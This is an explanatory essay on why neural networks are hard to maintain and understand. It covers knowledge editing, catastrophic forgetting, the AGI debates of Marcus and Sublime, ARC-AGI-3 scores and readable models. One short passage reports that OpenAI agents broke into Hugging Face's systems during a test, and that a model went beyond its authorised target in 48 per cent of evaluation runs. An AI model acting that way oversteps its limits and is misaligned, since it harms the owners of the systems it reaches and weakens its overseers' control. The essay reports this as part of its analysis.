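In May 2025, Friedrich Merz replaced Olaf Scholz as German chancellor. Somebody had to update any chatbot that still named Scholz, but this was maintenance rather than repair, because the answer had been correct the day before. The German broadcaster DW, one of 22 media organisations that tested AI assistants in 2025, was still getting the answer "Scholz" a month after Merz took office. The broadcasters' association behind the study reported that 20 per cent of all answers had major accuracy problems, a category that includes both outdated and invented details (EBU, 2025).

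### Technical debt and entanglement

In programming, a team takes on technical debt when it saves time now in a way that makes later changes harder. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014), in *Machine Learning*, compared systems that learn from data to a high-interest credit card, because teams can build them quickly but then need a lot of work to keep them running. A year later Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drew on experience at Google to explain why these systems are so hard to maintain.

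One reason is that a model adapts to the flaws in its data. Suppose a parcel company trains a model to predict fuel use from the weight of each load, but its scale reads 10 per cent low. The model learns to compensate by multiplying each reading by a number about 11 per cent too large. When a technician repairs the scale, the model starts to overestimate fuel use by 11 per cent. The technician has no reason to suspect that the repair made the predictions worse.

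Sculley and colleagues call the general problem entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When one input changes, retraining may alter the weights of all the others. In the pneumonia model, for example, the weight for asthma might change if the hospital stopped recording wheezing. The principle also applies to the choice of training data and the training settings. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) extends it to the number of layers in a network.

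Other debts build up outside the model. One team may use another team's predictions without telling anyone, and then have problems when that team's model changes. Or a shop may change its product numbers and give its model both the old and the new ones for a while. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, but the model still relies on them for some products. Standard tools can list which parts of an ordinary program depend on which others, but Sculley and colleagues found few such tools for data.

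Most of this has little to do with opacity. A readable logistic regression would also adapt to the faulty scale, and its weights would shift when an input disappeared. So critics who cite technical debt against neural networks are describing a problem with learning from data. Networks add a further problem because their internal units are also entangled, like the unit that dogs and buses shared.

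The debt may grow as companies let models take actions. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) points out that an AI agent's output can trigger actions in other systems or enter the agent's own stored memory. An outdated answer might influence later work even after someone corrects the model.

### Does a new input mean starting again?

Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist at the French engineering school ISEP, makes a stronger claim in *The AI Race* (2024). He argues that a network's input and output layers are fixed, and that if they change, training "must basically be done all over again from scratch". He says the same of any change to the architecture. If he were right, developers could never extend a network to a new kind of data without fully retraining it.

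The claim has a sound basis in arithmetic. A layer with 1,000 inputs has a grid of weights with 1,000 columns, so a 1,001st input has no column to multiply it. But engineers can add a column and keep the existing weights. They often set the new weights to zero at first, so the enlarged network behaves exactly as the old one did, and then train only the new part.

Edward Hu and colleagues used this idea in LoRA, a method they published in 2021. They freeze a layer's weights, W, and add the product of two much smaller grids:

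W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they add 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent of the number in W. B starts at zero, and training changes only B and A. Engineers call such an addition an adapter, and deleting it restores the original network exactly.

Developers have also added image processing to trained language models. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Haotian Liu and colleagues connected a network that could already process images to a language model that could already hold a conversation. The connection was a single grid of weights that converted the image network's output into a form the language model could process like words. At first they trained only this connection, on about 595,000 images with captions, which took four hours on eight graphics processors. They then also fine-tuned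 the language model on conversations about images, without having to teach it English again.

Sublime himself describes engineers keeping a trained encoder, the part of a network that extracts useful features, and building it into a larger network. He also concedes that knowledge from an earlier architecture could be reused. He objects that the reused part keeps its old limits, which is a fair point about an image network that was never trained on X-rays. But this does not show that a changed network must be retrained from scratch. His claim holds only in a weaker form, that a changed network usually needs some further training.

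Reusing trained parts creates its own maintenance work. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* warns that improving one part can make the combined system worse. If someone replaces the image network with a better one, the connection is still fitted to the old network's outputs, just as the fuel model was still fitted to the faulty scale.

### Four ways to change one fact

The most thorough way to teach a network about Merz is to train a new one on newer text. The new network also learns about his party and his ministers, and its training data still includes the older text needed to answer who was chancellor in 2024. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and no company would spend that on one fact.

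Fine-tuning the existing network on a few sentences about Merz takes very little computation, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it knew when it learns something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they taught it to add two, it soon forgot nearly all the sums with one. Gradient descent reduces the error on the current training examples, without checking whether the network still gives the right answers to examples that are no longer in the training set.

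How much a network forgets depends heavily on the order of training. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, divided 1,000 facts into five groups and taught them to Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. When they trained the model on one fact at a time, making sure it had learned each one before moving on, it later recalled 96 per cent of the last group but only 51 per cent of the first. When they went through all the facts several times in shuffled order, it recalled at least 97 per cent of every group.

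Researchers have also tried to edit the weights directly. The best-known method, ROME, finds a layer that seems to supply the fact and calculates a change to it. Suppose that the words "chancellor of Germany" produce the activity k, which the layer turns into the output Wk, and that the output needed for "Merz" is v*. In simplified form, the change to the weights is

ΔW = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (k·k)

With this change, k produces exactly v*. But another activity, k′, passes through the same weights, so its output shifts by (k·k′)/(k·k) times as much. In the earlier example, a dog produced the activity (1, 1) and a bus (1, 0), so editing the output for a dog would shift the output for a bus by half as much. ROME adjusts the calculation to disturb typical activity as little as possible. A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts changes to directions that should not affect a chosen body of knowledge.

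Yang and colleagues compared several editing methods after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. MEMIT is a version of ROME that edits many facts at once. The general score averages results on tests of knowledge, translation, mathematics and other abilities.

| Method | New facts recalled (%) | Recalled when reworded (%) | General score | Seconds per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | – | 57.3 | – |
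| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 9.90 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 12.31 |
| Fine-tuning one part of one layer, in shuffled batches | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 0.27 |

AlphaEdit did much worse on another model, Mistral 7B, reducing its general score from 44.8 to 15.1. The fine-tuning method did well on all three models in the comparison. Yang and colleagues then used it to put 100,000 facts into a model with 72 billion weights. The model recalled 99.8 per cent of them, but 57.6 per cent when they reworded the questions, and its general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. As new facts arrive, a developer can add them to a list and repeat the quick fine-tuning on the whole list.

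The fourth option, retrieval, leaves the weights unchanged. A search program finds a relevant document, such as a news report about Merz, and gives it to the model along with the user's question. The network remains as opaque as before, but this part of its knowledge is easy to maintain because anyone can read, correct, or delete the document.

### Why small edits can cause widespread damage

Repeated editing can make a model forget earlier edits and lose general abilities. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a reasoning model edited with ROME lost a little of its accuracy in mathematics after 10 edits and nearly all of it after 100. AlphaEdit did little damage to the same abilities.

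Ren and colleagues explain the damage by comparing the size of a change with the size of the signal it disturbs. For each direction in a layer's activity, they calculate

R = shift caused by the edit / usual size of the activity

An edit that shifts activity by 0.02 hardly matters in a direction where activity is usually about 10, because R, the shift divided by the usual activity, is only 0.002. Where activity is usually about 0.01, R is 2, and the edit overwhelms the signal. In the Llama model tested, activity in the strongest direction was more than a million times as large as in the weakest, so even a small edit could overwhelm the signal in some directions. Higher values of R went with worse results for the editing methods ROME and MEMIT, but not for AlphaEdit.

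The explanation is not settled, and Ren and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis that experiments could refute. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, attribute the damage to disruption of the strongest directions in the weights, and report that protecting those directions preserved most general abilities through up to 20,000 edits. Both accounts may be right, because one concerns activity and the other weights. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) adds that editing many facts together does less harm than editing them one after another, which fits what Yang and colleagues found for fine-tuning.

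The order of training may also explain some of the worst results. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), models that received medical facts one at a time through LoRA had almost no accuracy left after 50 to 100 updates. Yang and colleagues found that a method related to LoRA failed in the same way, recalling 4 per cent of 1,000 facts, but recalled 90 per cent when they shuffled the training. Ren and colleagues conclude that editing weights consistently damages a model, but the only simple fine-tuning they tested was a version that Yang and colleagues had already found to fail whether or not the training was shuffled. So the claim that nobody can safely update a network's weights is too strong.

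### Facts that follow from the changed fact

A person who learns that Merz is chancellor can work out that the chancellor now belongs to the Christian Democrats. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether edited language models can make similar inferences, such as who is married to the British prime minister after an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak. After editing with a method called MEMIT, an older model, GPT-J, recalled 96 per cent of its new facts but correctly answered only 7 per cent of the questions that depended on them. Before editing, it had correctly answered about 40 per cent of such questions.

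Ren and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer reasoning model. After a long series of AlphaEdit changes, it gave 46 per cent of the new facts and correctly answered 8 per cent of the questions about their consequences. With retrieval, the figures were 90 and 45 per cent. Retrieval makes each answer slower because the model has more to read. Yang and colleagues did not test consequences, so their fine-tuning method may teach a model to say "Merz" without changing what it infers from that. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that models updated with several methods often return to the old fact.

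A model given correct information can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified facts a model lacked, then supplied them with problems in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. The new facts helped surprisingly little, and sometimes the model did worse than with none. Adding more facts reduced performance further. The models sometimes ignored the new facts, or accepted them but reasoned badly. The study tested small open models and two of OpenAI's cheaper ones from 2025, so the results may overstate the problem in today's leading models. Models can draw correct conclusions from new facts. In an example from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), a model receives the invented fact that Marek Lepp is Estonia's head of state. Asked who leads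 the country of Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president, it works out that Ilves is Estonian and answers "Marek Lepp".

### How people learn and forget

People rarely have this trouble when they learn of a new chancellor, and the nurse didn't have it with the new drug dose. People also keep most of their older knowledge while they learn. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick reported a study of people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. They forgot much of it in the first few years, but most of what they still knew after about six years lasted another 25, even though most of them had hardly used it.

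The brain may avoid catastrophic forgetting by learning at two speeds. In an influential 1995 theory, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them, while the cortex absorbs them slowly, mixed with older memories. Yang and colleagues' shuffled training works on a similar principle. Researchers in continual learning, who aim to let networks learn from a stream of new material without forgetting, often use replay too, by mixing old examples with the new.

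People lose skills much more easily when they seldom use them. Few nurses restart a heart every week, so hospitals have to train them repeatedly. *A systematic review of retention of adult advanced life support knowledge and skills in healthcare providers* (2012) found that both knowledge and skills decline within six months to a year of a course, and that skills decline sooner. The American Heart Association's certificates nevertheless last two years. In a 2019 trial, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues assigned people to practise chest compressions and rescue breaths on a dummy at different intervals. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 15 per cent of those who practised once a year. More participants dropped out of the monthly group, which may have inflated its result.

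Doctors' knowledge can also become outdated even while they use it every day. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 assessments of doctors' performance, and in 32 of them doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure. Some had probably kept to what they learned as students after the recommended treatment changed. Ageing adds to the problem because speed of thought declines from early adulthood, though vocabulary keeps growing for decades. A network's weights do not deteriorate, so it becomes outdated only because the world has changed.

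### Cost, copies and continuity

A hospital that wants 500 nurses to follow a new procedure has to train each of them, and train them again when they forget. A developer who has updated one network can copy it to any number of computers. Every copy will have the same new skill and the same side effects from the update, whereas 500 nurses are unlikely to all misunderstand the procedure in the same way. The developer can also undo a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the hospital can't remove what the nurses have learned.

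Networks compare worst with people on continuity. A nurse learns while she works, and her colleagues do not retest her arithmetic or English after she takes a course on resuscitation. A network's weights stay the same between updates, so it learns nothing lasting from its work unless the software around it saves notes for later retrieval. After each update, the developer has to retest even the abilities that nobody meant to change. Customers often have to run their own tests too, because the company may replace the whole model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they had lost a model whose manner they knew and relied on, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users.

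## Whether an opaque system can be generally intelligent

Retesting a network after every update takes time and money, but a company can still build a more capable one. According to the capability argument, opacity stops such improvements short of AGI. The argument's two premises are that people can engineer general intelligence only if they understand its parts and can correct them, and that neural networks don't let them do so.

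Bottou's aircraft engine illustrates the first premise, since engineers cannot vouch for the engine unless they can vouch for its turbine blades. But people have often produced things that work without understanding them. Farmers bred sheepdogs thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a full account of how they act. The AI agents described earlier, which reduced ten kinds of failure in a small model, also succeeded by keeping what worked. A defender of the premise could reply with a prediction that trial and error will stall before developers reach general intelligence, because it requires so many abilities to work together.

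The second premise is partly false. Researchers can identify some of a network's features and change its answers by altering those features, though they understand only a small part of any large network.

Gary Marcus and Jérémie Sublime both doubt that networks alone can become AGI, and both complain about opacity. Their main reasons lie elsewhere.

### Marcus's experiment with odd numbers

In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to output the same number they received as input. Each network had one input unit and one output unit for every binary digit. For 7, which is 4 + 2 + 1, the units for 4, 2 and 1 were on. He trained the networks only on even numbers.

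| Number | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | In the training examples? | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | on | on | off | off | Yes | 12 |
| 14 | on | on | on | off | No | 14 |
| 15 | on | on | on | on | No | 14 |

The networks copied some even numbers they had not been trained on, but failed on all the odd ones. This is because gradient descent changes the weight on a connection in proportion to δ · x, where x is the activity of the unit at the start of the connection and δ depends on the error further along. Even numbers never turn on the input unit for 1, so x is always zero there during training, and the weights on that unit's connections stay at their arbitrary starting values. The output unit for 1 should be off in every training example, so it learns to stay off. Given 15, the network therefore copies the 8, the 4 and the 2 but drops the 1.

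Adding hidden units or layers did not help, nor did earlier training on odd numbers in a different context. Marcus concluded that these networks could fill in gaps between their examples but could not go beyond the region the examples covered. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning still had no general solution to this problem, and he gave this as his main reason for thinking that AGI would need other methods.

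Opacity does not cause this failure, since a reader can work out by hand why the network answers 14 when given 15. A readable model with one labelled weight for each pair of input and output digits would make the same mistake after the same training. A network that applied the same weights to each digit in turn would get 15 right, because it could learn from 2, 4 and 8 that a digit that is on should stay on. Marcus accepts that convolution, which reuses weights across an image, solves one class of problems like this, but objects that it works only for the kind of repetition that engineers have built in.

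### Sublime's case against networks

Sublime expects an AGI to be general, adaptable and creative, with common sense and a long-term memory. He argues that networks can't meet these requirements because their inputs and outputs are fixed, they depend on a measurable objective, and they can generalise only so far.

His claim that new inputs require training from scratch is too strong, as adapters and image-reading language models show. He also argues that, because the interface is fixed, it is "absolutely impossible" for a network to connect to systems it was not meant to reach. A language model can produce only tokens, but another program can carry them out as commands, so the model can search a database or operate a web browser. People also have a fixed interface, and they can use a microscope without any change to their eyes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging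 Face during a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that the company designed with this incident in mind. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

The objection to objectives starts from the fact that gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the weights change. Sublime doubts that anyone can write one for a task whose best answer is unknown. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this difficulty. The network gives each possible answer a probability, p, and each answer it tries earns a reward, R. Training then follows

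∇(average R) = average of (R · ∇ log p)

Only p has to change smoothly, so the reward R can be just 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The original AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against itself for such a reward. Somebody still has to decide what earns the reward. That is easy in Go but hard for an essay, so the objection still partly holds outside games, mathematics and programming.

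Sublime's last argument is a mathematical sketch. He uses L for how far a network's abilities extend beyond its training examples, so L is 0 if the network can handle only what it has seen. He assumes that L never falls as the set of examples grows, and that it approaches 0 as the set grows without limit. He infers that improvement must eventually stop for any fixed architecture. But a quantity that never falls and approaches 0 can never be positive. Taken literally, his assumptions imply that no network ever generalises, although he describes networks that do. Even without this slip, L could approach 0 simply because the examples covered nearly every problem, leaving almost nothing to extend to.

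His argument is stronger when applied to AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar defeated top players, but at first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew, whereas a human beginner can cope with a new map.

Sublime discusses opacity mainly in his conclusion, where he warns that people will struggle to assess the reliability of black boxes that invent facts. He treats this as a danger of using networks. He does criticize networks because gradient-based learning has no place for hand-written rules, which would also make decisions easier to understand, but his main complaint is about what such networks can learn.

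### The human mind as an existence proof

People are generally intelligent, even though nobody can trace a thought through the neurons of a human brain. So an opaque system can be generally intelligent. Mathematicians call this an existence proof, because one example shows that something is possible, even if it doesn't show how to make another.

The existence proof is sound, and it refutes the claim that an opaque system cannot be generally intelligent. It does not refute the first premise of the capability argument, which concerns what people can engineer. Similarly, birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people could build a machine that flew.

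Evolution produced the human mind without an engineer, through variations in the nervous systems of an immense number of animals over more than 500 million years. A company trying to build general intelligence has a few years and a limited supply of chips, and its investors may lose patience sooner.

Still, evolution is a better precedent for training a network than for designing an engine, because it produced general intelligence without anyone understanding the parts. Training is a much more efficient search in one respect, since backpropagation calculates which way to move every weight, while mutations are random. But evolution had the advantage of testing animals against the whole of the world they lived in, while developers can train a network only on what they can record, simulate or score. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so developers cannot infer from the human example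 whether training will reach AGI in ten years, or at all.

### Could people work out the algorithm of intelligence?

Azerbayev (2022) explores the disagreement in a short dialogue between two imaginary advisers to an AI researcher. Gottfried thinks that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough, because a child can recognise giraffes after seeing one photograph while networks need millions of examples. Edmund replies that the comparison is unfair, because a network starts from nothing while a child starts with DNA shaped by millions of years of evolution.

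Gottfried answers that nobody has to repeat that history, because the genome already contains the finished product. The two then find that they disagree about what Azerbayev calls the legibility hypothesis, the claim that people could work out the algorithm for general intelligence in human DNA and rebuild it. Gottfried puts the chance at perhaps 95 per cent and Edmund at perhaps 1 per cent. Azerbayev chose these numbers to show how much depends on the question, so they are not evidence for either side.

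The capability argument depends on something close to Gottfried's view. If people must understand a general intelligence to build it, and Edmund is right that they could never understand one, then they cannot build AGI with any technology. A critic who recommends a different technology therefore has to believe that general intelligence is simple enough for people to understand.

Gottfried cites the Python interpreter, a complex program of about one megabyte that a single programmer wrote. He puts the genome at two gigabytes, with only a small part devoted to intelligence, and thinks the whole field of AI could manage that part. Edmund objects that the interpreter shows only what people can write. He says the right question is how often they could decipher a program drawn at random from all those of similar complexity, since evolution did not select for readability. The microprocessor experiment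 gives Edmund some support, because the methods of neuroscience failed even on a chip that people had designed. But a random program is also a poor comparison, since biologists have worked out the genetic code and how the heart pumps, neither of which evolved to be understood.

Both advisers seem to overlook the possibility that Gottfried could decipher the genome's instructions for growing a brain, build a machine that follows them, and still be unable to read the resulting mind. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or less than one gigabyte. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, about 16,000 for every bit, so the genome can't list them one by one. It must instead contain instructions for growing a brain that then learns most of what it knows. Similarly, a programmer can already write a neural network's training procedure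 on a page and still be unable to read the network it produces.

### Marcus's tests of 2018 and the results of 2026

Marcus gave examples of commonsense questions that he thought deep learning essentially could not answer, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son George, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. These examples have since lost much of their value as a test, because Marcus and Ernest Davis published them in 2015 and a recent model's training text may include them.

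He also wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstract idea from a definition. His example was "schmister", meaning a sister aged between 10 and 21. Two years later, OpenAI's researchers told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and the model used the word correctly in a sentence of its own.

Other tests on his list were harder to pass from memory. He wanted systems that could answer school science questions, play unfamiliar games using what they had learned from other games, and assemble tents or furniture from instructions. In 2019 Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that relied heavily on language models, correctly answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an American eighth-grade science exam. Robots have made less visible progress. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as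 OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. That work is useful but much narrower than assembling any tent from its instructions.

The closest thing to his test with games is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A player receives no instructions, and has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. People can solve every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring discourages blind trial and error. For each level that the AI completes,

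score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI had already tested an earlier model with similar settings.

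| Model (2026) | Harness | Score on ARC-AGI-3 (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, best at the March launch | Official | 0.37 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with reasoning kept | 38.3 | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 | ARC Prize |

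Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. AlphaStar could not handle a new map in 2019, but seven years later Astra could handle new games. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the company was reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) covers the new model's results in office work, law and programming. It gives no new score for ARC-AGI-3 or FrontierMath, where the September model had left almost no room for improvement. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra evidently didn't delay development for long, but OpenAI may not have found their cause.

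These results weaken the first premise of the capability argument. Nobody can fully explain how Astra works, yet its developers gave it abilities that a leading critic had thought would need different tools. Progress could still stall before AGI, but a defender of the premise now has to explain why opacity would stop developers then when it has not stopped them so far.

### Why ARC Prize and Marcus deny that Astra is AGI

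OpenAI described Astra as the likely beginning of AGI. Franzen (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and results on puzzle games and mathematics problems can't establish that a system meets this definition.

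ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its organisers told Live Science, in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that a near-perfect score on its test does not prove AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

Marcus agrees. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he says that Astra falls short of conventional definitions, and that declaring AGI without defining it confuses the debate. Earlier that year, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus made the general case in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that some researchers have weakened it to mean high scores on standard tests.

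A test of new games partly addresses that complaint because it measures adaptation to the unfamiliar, but it leaves out a great deal. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) predicts that the model will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and do best where a computer can check the answer. He adds that no AI he knows of has managed any of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Nearly all people would also fail to write such books, so an AI's failure to do so is little evidence about whether it has reached human level.

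None of these objections depends on opacity. But Marcus also complains that OpenAI has revealed little about how Astra works, which leaves him less confident about what it can and cannot do. Opacity does make a system's abilities harder to judge, whether the opacity comes from secrecy or from the network itself. An engineer who understood why a program solved one problem could often predict which others it would solve. Outsiders can't do this with Astra, so they have to keep testing it, and they may disagree for years about whether they have tested enough.

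### Do the gains come from symbolic tools?

In December 2025, Marcus called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI and said that they lacked world models, meaning internal accounts of how things in the world behave (Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*). Two months earlier, he had told an audience at the Royal Society in London that the trend of "scaling", or improving models with more data and computing power, had begun to fade. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him calling the industry's plans a "trillion dollar bet".

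He would rather spend the money on neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to a symbolic one. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, cites a 2026 experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then puts the others back on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore

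M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three discs and 15 with four. Anyone who understands the rule can solve the puzzle with any number of discs, given enough patience.

Duggan and colleagues tested networks trained to control a robot against a system in which a network recognised the pieces and a symbolic program planned the moves. With three pieces, the combined system succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts and the best pure network in 34 per cent. With four, which neither kind of system had been trained on, the combined system succeeded in 78 per cent and the pure network in none. The combined system also used far less energy. Marcus acknowledges that the researchers built it for this one purpose, and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each new problem requires.

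ARC Prize's analysis suggests that Astra did something of this sort. In unfamiliar games, it wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. Marcus, who had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". He has a point. Sublime, too, had argued that gradient-based learning was incompatible with symbolic learning, but Astra was trained by gradient descent and relied on symbols.

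A sceptic might go further and credit the recent gains to the software around the network. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points to the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. Some harnesses do contribute the solution. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game with a hand-built harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The planning program likewise supplied the method in the Tower of Hanoi experiment.

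The harnesses that ARC Prize used with Astra gave it memory. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the test, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. Astra had to work out the rules of each game itself, and it scored 62.7 per cent even when it could carry forward only its own notes. A person doing long division on paper relies on the paper in much the same way, and we still credit the person with the calculation.

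So Marcus may be right that general intelligence needs symbols, and his opponents may also be right that a network can learn to produce them. If both are right, AGI would not require a different technology to supply the symbols. Marcus thinks the key question is how robust Astra's ability is. A puzzle game has a few fixed rules, and a player can test a guess about them in one move. Doctors and managers seldom work under such conditions, and nobody has yet shown that Astra's models of the world are reliable in work like theirs.

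## Whether another technology would be easier to understand

Astra wrote its own rules for the puzzle games it played, but nobody can read the network that produced them. A critic can therefore accept that networks may become AGI and still want to replace them with something people can read. The argument for replacing them requires that a legible alternative exists, that it can match a network's ability, and that it stays legible when it does. Legible alternatives, such as the pneumonia model with 56 terms, exist for small jobs. It is much less clear that one could do the work of a large language model and remain readable.

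### Readable models for tables of data

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests, she finds that deep networks often do no better than much simpler models. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained far more by reading its models, because this helped it find and correct mistakes in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Readable models predicted defaults as well as the black boxes did, and one of them won a prize.

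Her best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS produced the whole model from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
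- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least one prediction in a hundred to be included. On the Florida records, these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors into account, and if clerks enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

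However, COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network because it is opaque as a result of secrecy. Rudin points out that experts designed it by hand and that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. The electricity and credit comparisons are better evidence because they included models that are too complicated to follow.

Rudin also explains why readable models might do well in many fields. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well. If that group of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. Nobody has found a simple model that comes close to a large network at predicting text.

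Pictures have no ready-made columns either, but Rudin describes a partial solution. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues added a layer to an image network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. The network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training set. The label depends on a weighted sum of these resemblances, so the explanation describes part of the calculation. The modified network was about as accurate as the same network without the layer. But the layers that determine what counts as a resemblance are still an ordinary network.

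Rudin's evidence is a good reason for a court or hospital to try a readable model before it buys an opaque one. It doesn't apply to AGI, which would have to handle text, images and sound that no one has sorted into columns.

### Are the matrices to blame?

People on the discussion site LessWrong often call large neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a grid of numbers, such as a layer's weights). In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) objects that networks are hard to understand because of what they learn about, and that matrices have little to do with it. People write about all kinds of things, real and imagined, so any model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 must represent an enormous amount. People would struggle to understand such a model whatever form it took.

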